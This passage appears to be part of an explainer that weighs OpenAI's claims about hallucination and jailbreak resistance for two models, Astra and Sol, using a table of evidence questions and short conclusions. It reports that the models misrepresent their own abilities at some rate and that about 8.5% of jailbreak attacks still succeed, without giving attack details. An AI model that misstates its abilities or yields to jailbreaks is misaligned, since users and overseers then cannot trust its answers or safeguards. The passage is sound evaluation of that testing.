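| 5. How many cases were there, and how accurate was the judge? | OpenAI gives neither | The 95% interval of 88.4–94.4% implies roughly 330 attacks; OpenAI gives no error rates for the judge |
| 6. Is the comparison fair? | Same test for both models, but both rates changed twice in about a day | Same attacks for both models, but their design puts Sol at a disadvantage |
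| 7. Has anyone outside found the same? | Artificial Analysis found a large improvement on a different test | Outside teams attacked the protected system, which is a different target |

Based on the hallucination claim, Astra probably misrepresents its own abilities less often than Sol, at least at its best settings. The claim is not evidence that 4.2% of ChatGPT's answers will be wrong. Readers who want to know how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong can stop at question 1.

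The jailbreak claim is better supported. OpenAI defines the failure, describes the attacks and reports an uncertainty interval, and the gap between the models is far too wide to be chance. This is good evidence that Astra's own training protects it against this kind of attack much better than Sol's did. But the remaining 8.5% doesn't measure how many attackers would get through the product's filters, and a new kind of attack could work more often.
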